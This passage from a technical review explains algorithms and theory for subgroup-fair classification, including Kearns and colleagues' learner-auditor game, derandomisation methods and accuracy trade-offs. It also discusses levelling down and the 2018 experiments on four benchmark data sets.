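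In their experiments they set C to 10, which they describe as relatively small but apparently sufficient. As stated, the theorem then allows violations of more than γ + 0.1, so it would not even rule out the classifier that rejects every black woman, whose violation is 0.0625. But the proof supports a tighter bound, in which the excess violation multiplied by C is at most the reduction in error from breaking the limit, plus 2ν. If ignoring fairness would reduce error by only ten percentage points, setting C to 10 keeps the excess to about 0.01. A small C is therefore probably adequate where enforcing fairness reduces accuracy only slightly, and riskier where the reduction is large.

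### A provable algorithm and a practical one

Kearns and colleagues gave two ways to reach the equilibrium. The first provably runs in polynomial time. It uses a 1996 result by Freund and Schapire, which shows that if one player always plays a best response and the other has low regret, the averages of their strategies approach an equilibrium. Regret is the difference between a player's total loss and the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Agarwal and colleagues gave the low-regret role to the player that sets the multipliers, which is why their algorithm had to track every multiplier. Kearns and colleagues gave that role to the learner, so the auditor only plays best responses.

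The learner follows a rule called Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round it computes each training example's cost from all the auditor's past penalties, adds a small random amount to it, and finds the classifier with the lowest total cost. The noise prevents violent swings like the one in the example. The learner's strategy for the round is the whole distribution of classifiers that different noise would produce. That distribution is too large to write down, so the algorithm samples from it by solving the problem repeatedly with fresh noise. The auditor then finds the worst-treated group under that sample.

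The algorithm runs for T = 4√n × ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds, where δ (delta) is the probability that the guarantee fails. For 2,000 people and ν = δ = 0.05, that is about 100 million rounds, and each round calls the learner many millions of times to build the sample, so the algorithm is impractical at this size. Halving ν multiplies the number of rounds by sixteen. The theorem also assumes that both sides can solve their cost-sensitive problems exactly, which is intractable in the worst case. It shows that learning a fair classifier is not fundamentally harder than solving those two problems.

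The second algorithm, fictitious play, is the one Kearns and colleagues implemented. In each round, each player gives its best response to the average of the other's previous moves. The algorithm uses no noise or sampling, so a round takes one optimisation per player. In the example, averaging the penalty of 10 with the initial penalty of zero would first give 5. A positive label would then cost −2.75/n for a truly negative black woman and 2.25/n for other negative cases, so the learner would still accept only black women. Later responses have less effect, because by round 1,000 each one has a weight of only a thousandth in the average.

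Fictitious play is known to converge to an equilibrium only in the limit, with no polynomial bound on the number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues found that it converged well enough on real data. Their software, GerryFair, also replaces the exact solvers with regressions for both the learner and the auditor, so even the guarantee in the limit does not strictly apply. If the auditor's regression misses a group, as it can on the perfectly balanced race-and-sex data, it sets no penalty and the classifier stays the same.

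### The objection to randomised decisions

All these algorithms produce randomised classifiers, and randomising can lower error under the same fairness constraint. When the truly positive people are exactly the black men and white women, a randomised classifier can meet the selection-rate constraint at γ = 0.01 with 46% error, by using the perfect rule 8% of the time and accepting everyone the other 92%. Among classifiers that use only race and sex, the only deterministic ones that pass accept everyone or no one, with 50% error. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a similar example with exact statistical parity, where randomising lowers the error from 1/2 to 3/8.

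But a mixture can be fair even when the classifiers in it are not. The perfect rule on its own, for example, has a violation of 0.125. An organisation that draws one classifier at the start and uses it for every decision could end up with a very unfair one, so the guarantee requires a new draw for each decision. Two identical applicants can then get different answers, and so can one applicant who applies twice.

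Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, report that practitioners object to random classifiers on ethical grounds and because they are hard to test and debug. Randomness can also defeat a system's purpose. If a spam filter catches each copy of a message 99% of the time, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) raises two further objections to methods that randomise some people's decisions to equalise error rates. These methods discard information the decision-maker already has, and the resulting mistakes fall on people at random instead of on those whose cases are most uncertain. Both objections are weaker for a mixture of trained classifiers, since chance affects only the people about whom the classifiers disagree, although that is half the population in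 the example above.

One reply is that chance can be fair. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's account of lotteries. When more people have a claim to something than can receive it, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose by giving them a chance. This argument works well for school places or scarce medical treatment, but much less well for a classifier that flags defendants as dangerous, because there is no fixed number of flags to share out and no one has a claim to one.

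Another reply is to convert the randomised classifier into a deterministic one. The simplest way is to accept everyone whose probability of acceptance is above one half, but in the example that accepts everybody and loses the gain from randomising. Cotter and colleagues analyse an alternative called hashing. It calculates a fixed, random-looking number from each person's recorded features and accepts the person if their probability of acceptance is at least that number. The same record always gets the same answer, and across many people the rates stay close to the original ones. In a test on law-school data, the one-half rule changed the gap between a protected group's true positive rate (the share of truly positive people labelled positive) and the overall rate by up to 0.11, compared with 0.03 for hashing. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice data set, the one-half rule did slightly better.

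Hashing can give unrelated numbers to two people who differ only in some trivial detail. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove that it can treat similar people almost as inconsistently as possible. On some data sets, any two people, however similar, get different labels nearly half the time, even though the randomised classifier gave them almost identical chances. They show that drawing one random threshold and applying it to everyone preserves similar treatment perfectly on average, but can badly distort group rates. Suppose half the population has a 48% chance of acceptance and the other half 52%, which just satisfies γ = 0.01. There is a 4% chance that the threshold falls between the two, in which case everyone in the second half is accepted and everyone in the first is rejected. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues use a type of hashing that usually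 gives similar people the same number. This keeps the overall rates close to the original with only a modest loss of similar treatment, but it requires a suitable measure of similarity.

None of this automatically carries over to very large families of groups. Cotter and colleagues' bound on how far the rates can move grows with the square root of the number of rates that must stay close, so it gives no useful guarantee for millions of subgroups. Anyone who makes a subgroup-fair classifier deterministic should audit the result again.

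A more direct option is to keep the final multipliers and output the single classifier that minimises the resulting objective. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does this for users who need a deterministic classifier, accepting that it may be less accurate or mildly violate the constraints. But the violation need not be mild. Several classifiers can minimise the objective at an equilibrium, and in the 8%-and-92% example one of them is the perfect rule, which has a violation of 0.125. Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of multiplier values and choosing the classifier with the best trade-off. This works for a single yes-or-no attribute, but they consider it to require too much computation for an attribute with four values.

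### Adding a constraint only when a classifier breaks it

Němeček and colleagues avoid randomisation in their 2026 method by training one deterministic classifier with mixed-integer optimisation, the technique they also use for exact audits. The solver minimises a balanced error, in which the positive and negative classes count equally, and fairness for each group is a single linear constraint. Listing every constraint in advance would be impossible, so they use lazy constraints, which work like this:

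1. The solver starts with no fairness constraints and looks for an accurate classifier.
2. Whenever it finds a candidate, a search looks for a group whose violation exceeds γ.
3. If there is one, the solver adds that group's constraint, which rules out the candidate, and continues.
4. If there is none, the candidate is acceptable and the solver goes on looking for a more accurate one, until it can prove that none exists or runs out of time.

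The race-and-sex example shows how few groups can need constraints. Suppose again that the truly positive people are exactly the black men and white women, γ is 0.01 for selection rates, and the classifier can use only race and sex. The first candidate is the perfect rule. Suppose the search returns black women. With their constraint in place, the best remaining classifier accepts everyone except white men, at 25% error. The search then returns white men, who have a violation of 0.1875. After that second constraint, the best the solver can do is accept everyone or no one, which leaves no violation in any of the eight groups defined by race, sex or both. Requiring a deterministic classifier raises the final error to 50%, four points more than the randomised classifier achieved at the same γ.

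Real data sets also needed few constraints. On the family of 56 million conjunctions, the solver added about ten groups on average, and it never added more than 47 in a run on the five Census data sets. Those runs had a four-hour limit, so some might have added more groups with more time.

A constraint in this method stays in force once the solver adds it, whereas a penalty in the game only discourages violations. The method also needs no cap C and no averaging over rounds. If every search for a violating group runs to completion, the final classifier satisfies the limit γ exactly on its training data, apart from rounding. Němeček and colleagues stopped each search after five minutes, but their linear classifiers still met the limit almost exactly on the training data. The guarantee does not carry over to new data, where violations sometimes rose slightly above the limit.

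The main drawback is that this method is hard to scale. The game can use almost any learner that accepts weighted examples, but here the solver has to represent the classifier as linear constraints. Němeček and colleagues trained linear classifiers and short rule sets on 10,000 people at a time, and with rule sets of three terms the solver sometimes had trouble finding an accurate model. They suggest pairing their exact search for groups with a faster training method, such as the gradient-based methods used for neural networks. That would remove the weakest part of GerryFair, its regression auditor, but the solver could no longer prove that no more accurate fair classifier exists.

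## What theory says about the loss of accuracy

No training method that meets the fairness constraints can beat the most accurate classifier that meets them. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is therefore how much that classifier's error exceeds that of the best unconstrained one.

### Limits that always apply

Adding a constraint can only remove classifiers from the allowed set, so the lowest achievable error can stay the same or rise, but not fall. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, summarise this as "demanding more fairness can never improve performance". If the group family includes the single-attribute groups as well as the intersections, enforcing subgroup fairness therefore lowers the best achievable accuracy at least as much as enforcing marginal fairness at the same γ.

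The "if" is needed because constraining only the intersections can be less strict than constraining the marginal groups, as in the forty-person example from Kim and colleagues. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) prove in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* that fairness to every intersection guarantees fairness to the broader groups, but they measure the gap without multiplying it by group size. Women's selection rate is an average of the rates for black women and white women, so if both are within two points of the overall rate, the average is too. When gaps are multiplied by group size, they add up, so a designer who constrains only the four intersections of race and sex has to hold each to γ/2 to guarantee γ for each sex and race.

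The loss of accuracy also has an upper limit, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label always satisfies the fairness constraint. If that label is the more common one, the classifier's error is the share of people with the rarer outcome, and the best fair classifier can do no worse. If 25% of people are truly positive and the unconstrained classifier has 15% error, enforcing fairness cannot raise the error by more than ten percentage points, however many groups there are. But a small loss of accuracy can still make a classifier useless. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that if fewer than 1% of people have a certain cancer, predicting that nobody has it is over 99% accurate. Enforcing fairness could then reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point and leave a test that never detects the cancer.

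Between these limits, Menon and Williamson prove that the trade-off curve for a single attribute is convex for fairness measures such as the difference in selection rates. The same holds for many groups if randomised classifiers are allowed. Using each of two classifiers half the time gives the average of their errors, and no group's violation is larger than the average of its two violations. If the unconstrained classifier has a largest violation of 0.04 and exact parity lowers accuracy by six points, then γ = 0.02 lowers it by at most three. Each further reduction in unfairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as an equal reduction before it.

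These results concern the lowest achievable error. A heuristic learner may not reach it, and enforcing fairness can raise or lower error on people outside the training data, so experiments sometimes find no loss of accuracy, or even a gain.

### Four groups with different shares of positives

Suppose again that race and sex are independent and evenly split, and that an employer can predict every applicant's outcome perfectly. The outcome is positive for 60% of black men and of white women, and for 40% of black women and of white men. The share of positive outcomes is therefore 50% among men, women, black people and white people.

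A classifier that selects all the truly positive people and nobody else makes no errors and satisfies marginal parity exactly. Its violation for each intersection is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

Exact parity across the intersections requires one common selection rate. If the rate is 50%, the classifier has to reject ten truly positive people out of every hundred black men or white women, and accept ten truly negative people out of every hundred black women or white men, for an error of 10%. Any common rate from 40% to 60% gives the same overall error, though the errors fall on different groups. At 60%, black men and white women have no errors, while black women and white men have 20%.

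A tolerance of γ lets each intersection's rate differ from the overall rate by 4γ, because each group is a quarter of the population. The rates can then be 50% plus 4γ and 50% minus 4γ, and every group's error falls by 4γ:

minimum error = 0.10 − 4γ, for γ up to 0.025

At γ = 0.01 the minimum error is 6%, because the true shares differ by 20 points and the constraint allows the selection rates to differ by at most 8γ, or 8 points.

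Requiring equal false positive rates, by contrast, does not reduce accuracy here, since a perfect classifier has no false positives in any group. The choice of fairness criterion can therefore affect accuracy as much as the number of groups does.

That result depends on perfect prediction, though. If the classifier uses only race and sex, the most accurate rule accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else, with 40% error. The false positive rate is 100% in those two groups and zero in the other two. The table compares the lowest possible errors in the two situations, allowing randomised classifiers.

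| Constraint | Error with perfect prediction | Error with only race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% |
| Exact marginal parity | 0% | 40% |
| Subgroup parity at γ = 0.01 | 6% | 49.2% |
| Exact subgroup parity | 10% | 50% |
| Exactly equal false positive rates in every subgroup | 0% | 50% |

Exact subgroup parity lowers accuracy by ten points in both columns. A tolerance of 0.01 recovers four of those points in the first column but less than one in the second, because the unconstrained classifier in the second column starts with a violation of 0.125, five times the violation in the first.

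### The best possible classifier

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one that someone would use if they knew each person's true probability of being positive, given the information available. Without constraints, and with both kinds of error counting equally, it accepts everyone whose probability is above one half. Menon and Williamson worked out how this changes when the classifier must also be fair with respect to one yes-or-no attribute. For selection rates, it accepts a person if:

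p − 1/2 > λ × (q − c)

Here p is the person's probability of being positive and q is their probability of belonging to the protected group, both given the classifier's inputs. The multiplier λ sets how strongly fairness counts, and c is a constant. With λ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 60% for members and 40% for everyone else if group membership is an input. If it isn't, but the other inputs make someone 80% likely to be a member, their threshold is 56%.

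The loss of accuracy comes from the decisions that these new thresholds reverse. Reversing a decision about someone with probability p adds |2p − 1| errors on average, so it adds 0.1 errors if p is 55% and a full error if the outcome is certain. This explains the ten-point loss in both columns of the table. With perfect prediction, exact parity reverses 10% of the decisions, and each reversal adds a full error. With only race and sex, exact parity reverses half of the decisions (by accepting everyone, for example), and each reversal adds 0.2 errors.

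If the unconstrained optimum already meets the fairness limit, enforcing the limit causes no loss of accuracy. Menon and Williamson and *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) both show this for a single constraint. The same is true for a large family of groups, so it makes sense to audit the ordinary classifier first. If a completed search finds no violation above γ, requiring subgroup fairness at that level does not reduce accuracy on that data.

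With overlapping groups, one person can be subject to several constraints at once. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo prove that, even so, the best classifier only has to distinguish people by their complete combination of protected attributes. It is a mixture of two rules, whose settings and mixing proportions depend on that combination. For selection rates and the violation γ, the learner's costs in the game between learner and auditor lead to this threshold:

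threshold = 1/2 + 1/2 × the sum, over penalised groups, of λ × (α − m)

α is the group's share of the population, m is 1 for members and 0 for others, and λ is positive if the classifier selects the group too rarely. Suppose the penalties are 0.2 for women and 0.1 for black people. The thresholds are then 42.5% for black women, 47.5% for white women, 52.5% for black men and 57.5% for white men.

Penalties on single attributes always add together in this way, so they can't raise the thresholds for black men and white women while lowering them for black women and white men, as the four-group example requires. Only a penalty on an intersection can do that, which is why marginal constraints don't correct fairness gerrymandering.

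The result also shows that a fair classifier can be much simpler than the list of constraints it satisfies. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 conjunction rules but only 1,024 complete combinations of values, so the best classifier never needs more than 1,024 sets of thresholds. In principle, a designer could estimate everyone's probability once and then adjust the thresholds without retraining, but this requires good estimates for rare combinations and permission to use protected attributes when making decisions.

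*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) covers the case where the classifier cannot use the sensitive attributes. The classifier then weights each group's adjustment by the probability that the person belongs to that group, as in the single-attribute case. The theory allows a tolerance on either the difference or the ratio between groups' rates, and it applies to both intersections and overlapping single-attribute groups. The experiments used only two sexes and two racial categories, so they offer little guidance on families of thousands of groups.

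These results describe what is possible with the data when any classifier is permitted. Someone restricted to linear rules or short decision trees may be unable to give every combination its own threshold, so they may have to give up more accuracy to reach the same γ.

### When single-attribute fairness is nearly enough

If a marginally fair classifier also happens to treat the intersections alike, enforcing subgroup fairness does not reduce accuracy further. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) ask when this can be expected. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which two groups receive a given decision, taken for the worst pair of groups. Unlike γ, this measure ignores group size.

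Unfairness across intersections is provably at most the sum of the single-attribute values if the protected attributes are independent of one another both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. In the race-and-sex example, the attributes are independent in the population but not among people who receive the same decision, because every accepted man is black and every accepted woman is white. Each attribute alone therefore has zero unfairness, while the ratio between the acceptance rates of the best- and worst-treated intersections is infinite.

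For yes-or-no decisions, the two conditions can both hold exactly only if at most one attribute is related to the decisions. Suppose, for example, that half of all people are accepted, and that men and black people each make up 60% of the accepted and 40% of the rejected. If race and sex are independent within both sets, black men are 36% of the accepted and 16% of the rejected, and so 26% of the population. But men and black people are each half of the population, so independence there would require 25%. Molina and Loiseau themselves call the conditions too strong to expect in practice.

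They still use the sum as an estimate. Because it adds logarithms, it amounts to multiplying ratios: if women are selected at 80% of men's rate and black people at 80% of white people's, the estimate is that black women are selected at 64% of white men's rate. To turn this into a guarantee, they add a term for how far the attributes are from meeting the conditions, and they let the guarantee fail for a share δ of randomly drawn comparisons between groups:

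bound = sum of single-attribute values + 2√2 × s / √δ

The quantity s is zero only when both conditions hold. With δ = 0.1, the bound multiplies s by almost nine, so when s is 0.1, the bound allows the ratio between two groups to be 2.4 times the estimate.

Molina and Loiseau tested this on 1990 US Census data with about 2.5 million records, using a classifier that predicted poverty and twelve different sets of eight protected attributes. The estimate was reasonably close to the true unfairness on average, but the bound was far above it, and they call their bounds "not very effective". On randomly generated distributions with ten attributes, which they consider one of the worst cases, the estimate was close to zero whatever the true unfairness. The estimate improved on the Census data when they merged related attributes into one with more values, wherever there were enough people to do so.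 Near-independence is therefore a reason to expect little extra loss of accuracy from subgroup fairness, but checking single attributes cannot replace auditing the intersections.

### Whether equality makes some groups worse off

An algorithm can equalize rates by treating the worst-off group better or by treating the others worse. Philosophers call the second approach levelling down. The levelling-down objection is that harming some people can't be an improvement when nobody benefits. In 1971, for example, the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them, which treated black and white residents equally but left black residents without a public pool.

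Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fair machine learning does this by default. Parity requires groups to have the same rate but doesn't specify what it should be, and designers usually choose the rate with the lowest error. Reversing uncertain decisions adds the least error, and every group has some, so the most accurate solution usually raises one group's rate and lowers another's. The thresholds of 40% and 60% in the single-attribute example have this effect.

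Their main illustration is an imaginary lung cancer screening system that misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Flagging more black patients whose risk is uncertain finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the system can close it by flagging fewer white patients. This leaves more cancers undiagnosed among white patients without helping black patients.

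To see whether real software behaves like this, they ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a toolkit that includes Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient method, on Adult, a widely used data set for predicting income. They allowed deeper decision trees than the original and tried three criteria: equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. Each time, the worse-treated sex did better and the other did worse. A method from AIF360 gave a similar result on credit data. They acknowledge that such a drop does not prove the harm was avoidable. They blame the usual practice of reporting only the gap between groups, which hides who gained and who lost.

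Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. On Adult's training data, as they raised the minimum selection rate, the disadvantaged sex's rate climbed until it matched the other's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell steeply at high minimums because more than three quarters of the people in Adult are in the negative class. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, lets users impose such minimums, or combine a parity constraint with a requirement that prevents levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also combines equality with a baseline for each group.

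One reply is that places are often limited. In the four-group example, a common rate of 60% leaves no group worse off than under the perfect classifier, and it has the same 10% error as a common rate of 50%. But it requires hiring 60% of applicants. An employer with jobs for only half of them has to lower two groups' rates to raise the others. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates this unavoidable levelling down from the kind caused by the fairness method, and questions whether anyone who could select everybody would need machine learning. Mittelstadt and colleagues largely agree, since they object to losses that are not needed to help another group.

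They also accept that levelling down can be a useful tactic. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, to press the state to extend the right to everyone. A developer could likewise withhold a model that works well for only some groups, but an algorithm that quietly lowers one group's rate creates no such pressure.

Another difficulty is that levelling up doesn't settle which quantity must stay above the minimum, just as egalitarianism doesn't settle what should be equal (*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, 2024). A minimum selection rate makes sense for job offers but would be perverse when the people selected go to prison.

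The objection is strongest against equal false positive rates when a positive label is harmful, since the auditor's penalties can reward the learner for wrongly flagging people. A fixed ceiling on every group's false positive rate would remove that reward, because no group could violate it by having too few false positives. The ceiling is still a linear constraint, so the same kind of learner and auditor could enforce it. For criminal justice, a ceiling seems better than requiring equal rates, though it replaces equality with something closer to a guarantee of low error in each group.

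Levelling down has also occurred outside experiments. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a system Meta introduced under a legal settlement reduced disparities on the agreed measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs. Reports of a fairness gain should therefore give each group's rate before and after, as well as the gap between groups, whatever the fairness criterion.

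### Accuracy measured on biased records

This section has so far treated recorded outcomes as the truth. Foulds and colleagues questioned this, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* adds an example from policing. Where police patrol more, they find more crime, and a model trained on their records sends police back to the same places. According to the review, this can happen even if the starting records are random. A classifier that matches such records perfectly may be reproducing patrol patterns.

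A fairness constraint can lower real error while raising measured error. Suppose that half of the people in each of the four intersections are qualified, and that the classifier's inputs reveal who they are. Suppose also that past managers wrongly marked 60% of the qualified black women as failures but recorded everyone else correctly. In the records, only 40% of qualified black women succeeded, so the classifier that is most accurate on those records rejects all black women.

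| Constraint, applied to the records | Measured error | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12.5% |
| Equal false positive rates | 5% | 12.5% |
| Equal true positive rates | 7.5% | 0% |
| Statistical parity | 7.5% | 0% |

Parity removes every mistake here, because the most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to accept the qualified people in every group. It still appears to lower accuracy by 2.5 points. Requiring equal true positive rates has the same effect, because the records still contain some successful black women, all of whom the unconstrained classifier rejects.

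Requiring equal false positive rates doesn't help when the records wrongly list most qualified black women as negative. A classifier that rejects every black woman has no false positives among them, and it has none in the other groups either, so it meets the constraint with no measured loss of accuracy. Accepting the qualified black women would count as unfair, because most of them would be recorded as false positives. An error-rate constraint is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes that define the errors, and this limitation applies to Kearns and colleagues' main algorithm, which equalises false positive rates.

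The argument fails if the managers' records were right and black women with those characteristics really did succeed 40% of the time, perhaps because they were treated badly on the job. The 2.5 points would then be real mistakes, but the data would be identical, so nobody could distinguish the two cases using the records alone. Parity recovered the truth in the first case only because the true shares were equal and the inputs revealed who was qualified.

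Biased records are therefore a good reason to distrust a measured loss of accuracy, but they don't show that true accuracy stays the same or improves. Showing that requires evidence from outside the records. For example, assessors who don't know the candidates' race or sex could regrade a sample of their work.

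## The first experiments, on four data sets

The claim that subgroup fairness reduces accuracy only slightly goes back to 2018. Kearns and colleagues ended the paper that introduced the learner and the auditor with an experiment on one data set, and later that year they ran a larger study on four. They wrote in the larger study's abstract that large gains in fairness were possible "with mild costs to accuracy". They had started with three doubts: the regressions that replace the exact solvers might fail, the large number of constraints might ruin accuracy, and the method might be unnecessary if fairness on single attributes also produced subgroup fairness.

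### Small data sets, two of them cut down

| Data set | Records | Prediction | Features | Protected attributes | Error of always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High rate of violent crime | 128 | 18, mostly about race | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passes the bar exam | 10 | 4, covering race, income, age and gender | 49% |
| Student | 396 | Performance in a mathematics course | 30 | 5, covering age, gender, relationships and alcohol use | 47% |
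| Adult | 2,021 | Earns $50,000 or more | 14 | 3: age, race and gender | 50% |

Each record in Communities and Crime describes a US community, not a person, using figures from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police forces and 1995 FBI crime statistics. A community counts as positive if its violent crime rate reaches the 70th percentile. The protected attributes include the percentage of residents in each racial group, each group's average income and its share of the local police force. A subgroup is therefore a set of places, such as towns with many Hispanic residents and few Hispanic officers, and a false positive is a low-crime place labelled high-crime. Kearns and colleagues chose this data set because it has many protected attributes, all of them numerical, which makes it a demanding test of the algorithm. The data set is less informative about how a classifier would treat individuals.

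The Law School and Adult data used in the experiments were samples from much larger data sets. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists 20,798 records from 1991 in the full Law School data, with about eight passes for every fail, and 48,842 records from 1994 in Adult, with about three people in the lower income class for every one in the higher. Predicting that everyone passes would have been wrong for only 11% of the full Law School data, and Kearns and colleagues thought such imbalance made it hard to compare errors sensibly. They therefore drew random samples in which the two outcomes were about equally common. Balanced samples could have held roughly 4,600 law students or 22,000 adults, but the ones they drew were smaller.

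Balancing also changes the size of the violation, because the gap in false positive rates is multiplied by the group's truly negative members as a share of all the data. If passing is the positive label in Law School, balancing raised the share of negative cases from 11% to about half, so the same gap in rates gives a violation more than four times as large. In Adult, balancing lowered that share from about three quarters to half, so the violation is about a third smaller. The errors and violations from these samples don't carry over directly to the original populations.

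The classifiers and subgroups were linear threshold rules, which the software fitted with regressions. On Communities and Crime, the classifier could use every feature, including the protected ones. Kearns and colleagues varied γ from 0 to about 0.03 and saw no qualitative difference when they raised the cap on the auditor's penalties above 10. They measured all errors and violations on the training data because they wanted to study the algorithm's behaviour rather than how well its classifiers generalise.

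### The trade-off on Communities and Crime

Without a fairness constraint, the classifier had 12% error and the auditor found a violation of 0.026. With constraints, the violation fell below 0.005 and the error rose to 16%. If a group's truly negative members make up a tenth of the data, the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate shrinks from 26 percentage points to less than five.

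Multiplying a violation by the number of records converts it into a count of false positives. At a violation of 0.026, the worst-treated group had about 52 more or fewer false positives than it would have had at the overall rate. At a violation below 0.005, the difference was less than ten. Reducing the violation this far added about 80 mistakes across the whole data set.

The curve in the original paper extends further, from about 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to about 21% error with none. The table combines the figures from the two papers. The papers used slightly different numbers of features, but the later curve also spans nearly ten points of error.

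| Largest violation found | Error | Communities misclassified | Advantage over always predicting low crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.026 | 12% | 239 | 18 points |
| Below 0.005 | 16% | 319 | 14 points |
| Zero | About 21% | About 419 | 9 points |
| Zero, by always predicting low crime | 30% | 598 | None |

Whether these losses are mild is a matter of judgement. The first four percentage points of added error removed more than four fifths of the violation, but they meant a third more mistakes than before. Removing the remaining violation, less than a fifth, added about five more points. Eliminating the violation entirely therefore gives up half of the classifier's advantage over a rule that ignores the data. Calling the loss mild is reasonable for someone who wants a large reduction in unfairness and can tolerate a small remainder, but hard to defend for someone who insists on equal rates.

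A classifier can also reach a violation of zero by making no false positives, even if it misses most high-crime communities. One that flagged 30% of them and nothing else would have exactly 21% error. More generally, no group's violation can exceed the share of all records that are false positives, so a classifier that rarely flags anything is automatically fair by this measure. Kearns and colleagues plotted error and violation but not false positive rates, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from spreading mistakes more evenly and how much from flagging fewer communities.

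The loss of accuracy varied on the other data sets. On Student, reducing the violation to zero raised the error by two percentage points, which means about eight more of the 396 students were misclassified. The Law School curve was roughly a straight line, so equal reductions in the violation added about the same amount of error. The Adult curve was uneven. In some stretches the violation fell steeply with almost no extra error, and in others small reductions added much more error. Kearns and colleagues gave no exact figures for the Law School and Adult curves.

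### Whether single-attribute fairness would have been enough

Kearns and colleagues tested whether marginal fairness also produces subgroup fairness. They trained classifiers with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient method, then ran the subgroup auditor on those classifiers.

On Communities and Crime, Adult and Student, the marginally trained classifiers still had clear subgroup violations, and the classifiers trained for subgroup fairness did considerably better. On the first two data sets, tightening the single-attribute constraints reduced the subgroup violation, though by less than constraining subgroups directly. On Student, there was no consistent relationship between the single-attribute constraints and the subgroup violation. On Law School, however, the marginally trained classifiers came very close to the subgroup curve, so enforcing fairness on single attributes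 gave nearly all of the subgroup fairness as well.

Law School's small number of protected attributes does not seem to explain the result, because Law School has four and Adult, where the gap between the two methods was large, has only three. The result probably depends on how the attributes relate to each other and to the classifier's mistakes, as the theory of marginal and intersectional fairness suggests, though the experiment did not test this.

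On all four data sets, the first reductions in marginal unfairness caused little or no increase in error. The same was true of the first reductions in subgroup unfairness on some of the data sets, but on Law School error rose steadily from the start. The study gives no single figure for how much more accuracy is lost with subgroup fairness than with marginal fairness. The two measures of unfairness are also not directly comparable, because marginal unfairness is the maximum violation over a handful of groups and subgroup unfairness is the maximum over a vast number.

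Student is the only data set for which Kearns and colleagues gave figures for both methods. At best, marginal training reduced the subgroup violation to 0.002 and raised error by over three points, while subgroup training reduced the violation to zero and raised error by two points. This favours subgroup training, but the differences are small. With 396 records, a violation of 0.002 amounts to less than one false positive, and one point of error to four students.

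The comparison also has a flaw that affects Communities and Crime most. The marginal method can handle only attributes with separate categories, so Kearns and colleagues split every numerical attribute at its mean. The method therefore compared communities where the percentage of black residents was above average with all the others. A threshold rule can split communities at any percentage, for example to pick out those that are almost entirely black. Some of the unfairness that marginal training missed may therefore have been in groups defined by a single attribute split at a different point, rather than in intersections of attributes. Dividing each attribute more finely would have separated the two explanations.

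In a few cases, marginally trained classifiers slightly beat the subgroup curve on both error and subgroup violation. This could not happen with exact solvers, because the subgroup curve would contain the best available trade-offs. Kearns and colleagues attributed these cases to the imperfect regressions in both methods. The cases are a reason to give little weight to small differences between the curves.

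### Checking the auditor by brute force

Because the regression auditor can miss groups, Kearns and colleagues ran a separate check on Communities and Crime. They reduced the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and of black residents. They trained with the usual auditor, and in every round a second program measured the violation for each of 400 threshold rules, which covered a grid of possible weights on the two attributes.

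The unconstrained classifier's largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the rules had a violation above 0.02. It wrongly flagged communities with many white and few black residents more often than average, and mostly black communities less often. By round 7 this pattern had reversed, and by round 13 it had switched back. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 no rule on the grid had a violation above 0.0028, a tenth of the original maximum.

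This is good evidence that the regression auditor works with two attributes. It is weaker evidence for eighteen, where there are far more possible groups and an equally fine grid would be impossibly large. Even with two attributes, the grid did not cover every threshold rule. It included only rules with a threshold of zero. Doubling both weights in such a rule leaves the group unchanged, so the 400 rules describe fewer than 400 different groups.

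The auditor may also have missed a slightly worse-treated group. With all 18 attributes, it found a violation of 0.026 in the unconstrained classifier, but the grid found 0.028 using only two of them. Any group defined by a rule over two attributes also belongs to the family over 18, so if both runs started from the same classifier, which seems likely, the regression overlooked the group the grid found. The difference is small here, but on Census data Němeček and colleagues found notably larger violations than this auditor did, even though their search of threshold groups ran out of time.

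### When the game settles and when it doesn't

Because theory promises only that fictitious play converges in the limit, Kearns and colleagues watched how it behaved over thousands of rounds.

On Communities and Crime, the algorithm worked much as the theory predicts. After a period of large swings, most error curves had flattened by round 6,000, and most runs had roughly converged by round 8,000. With a few exceptions, a larger γ meant lower error. The algorithm also converged within thousands of rounds on Law School.

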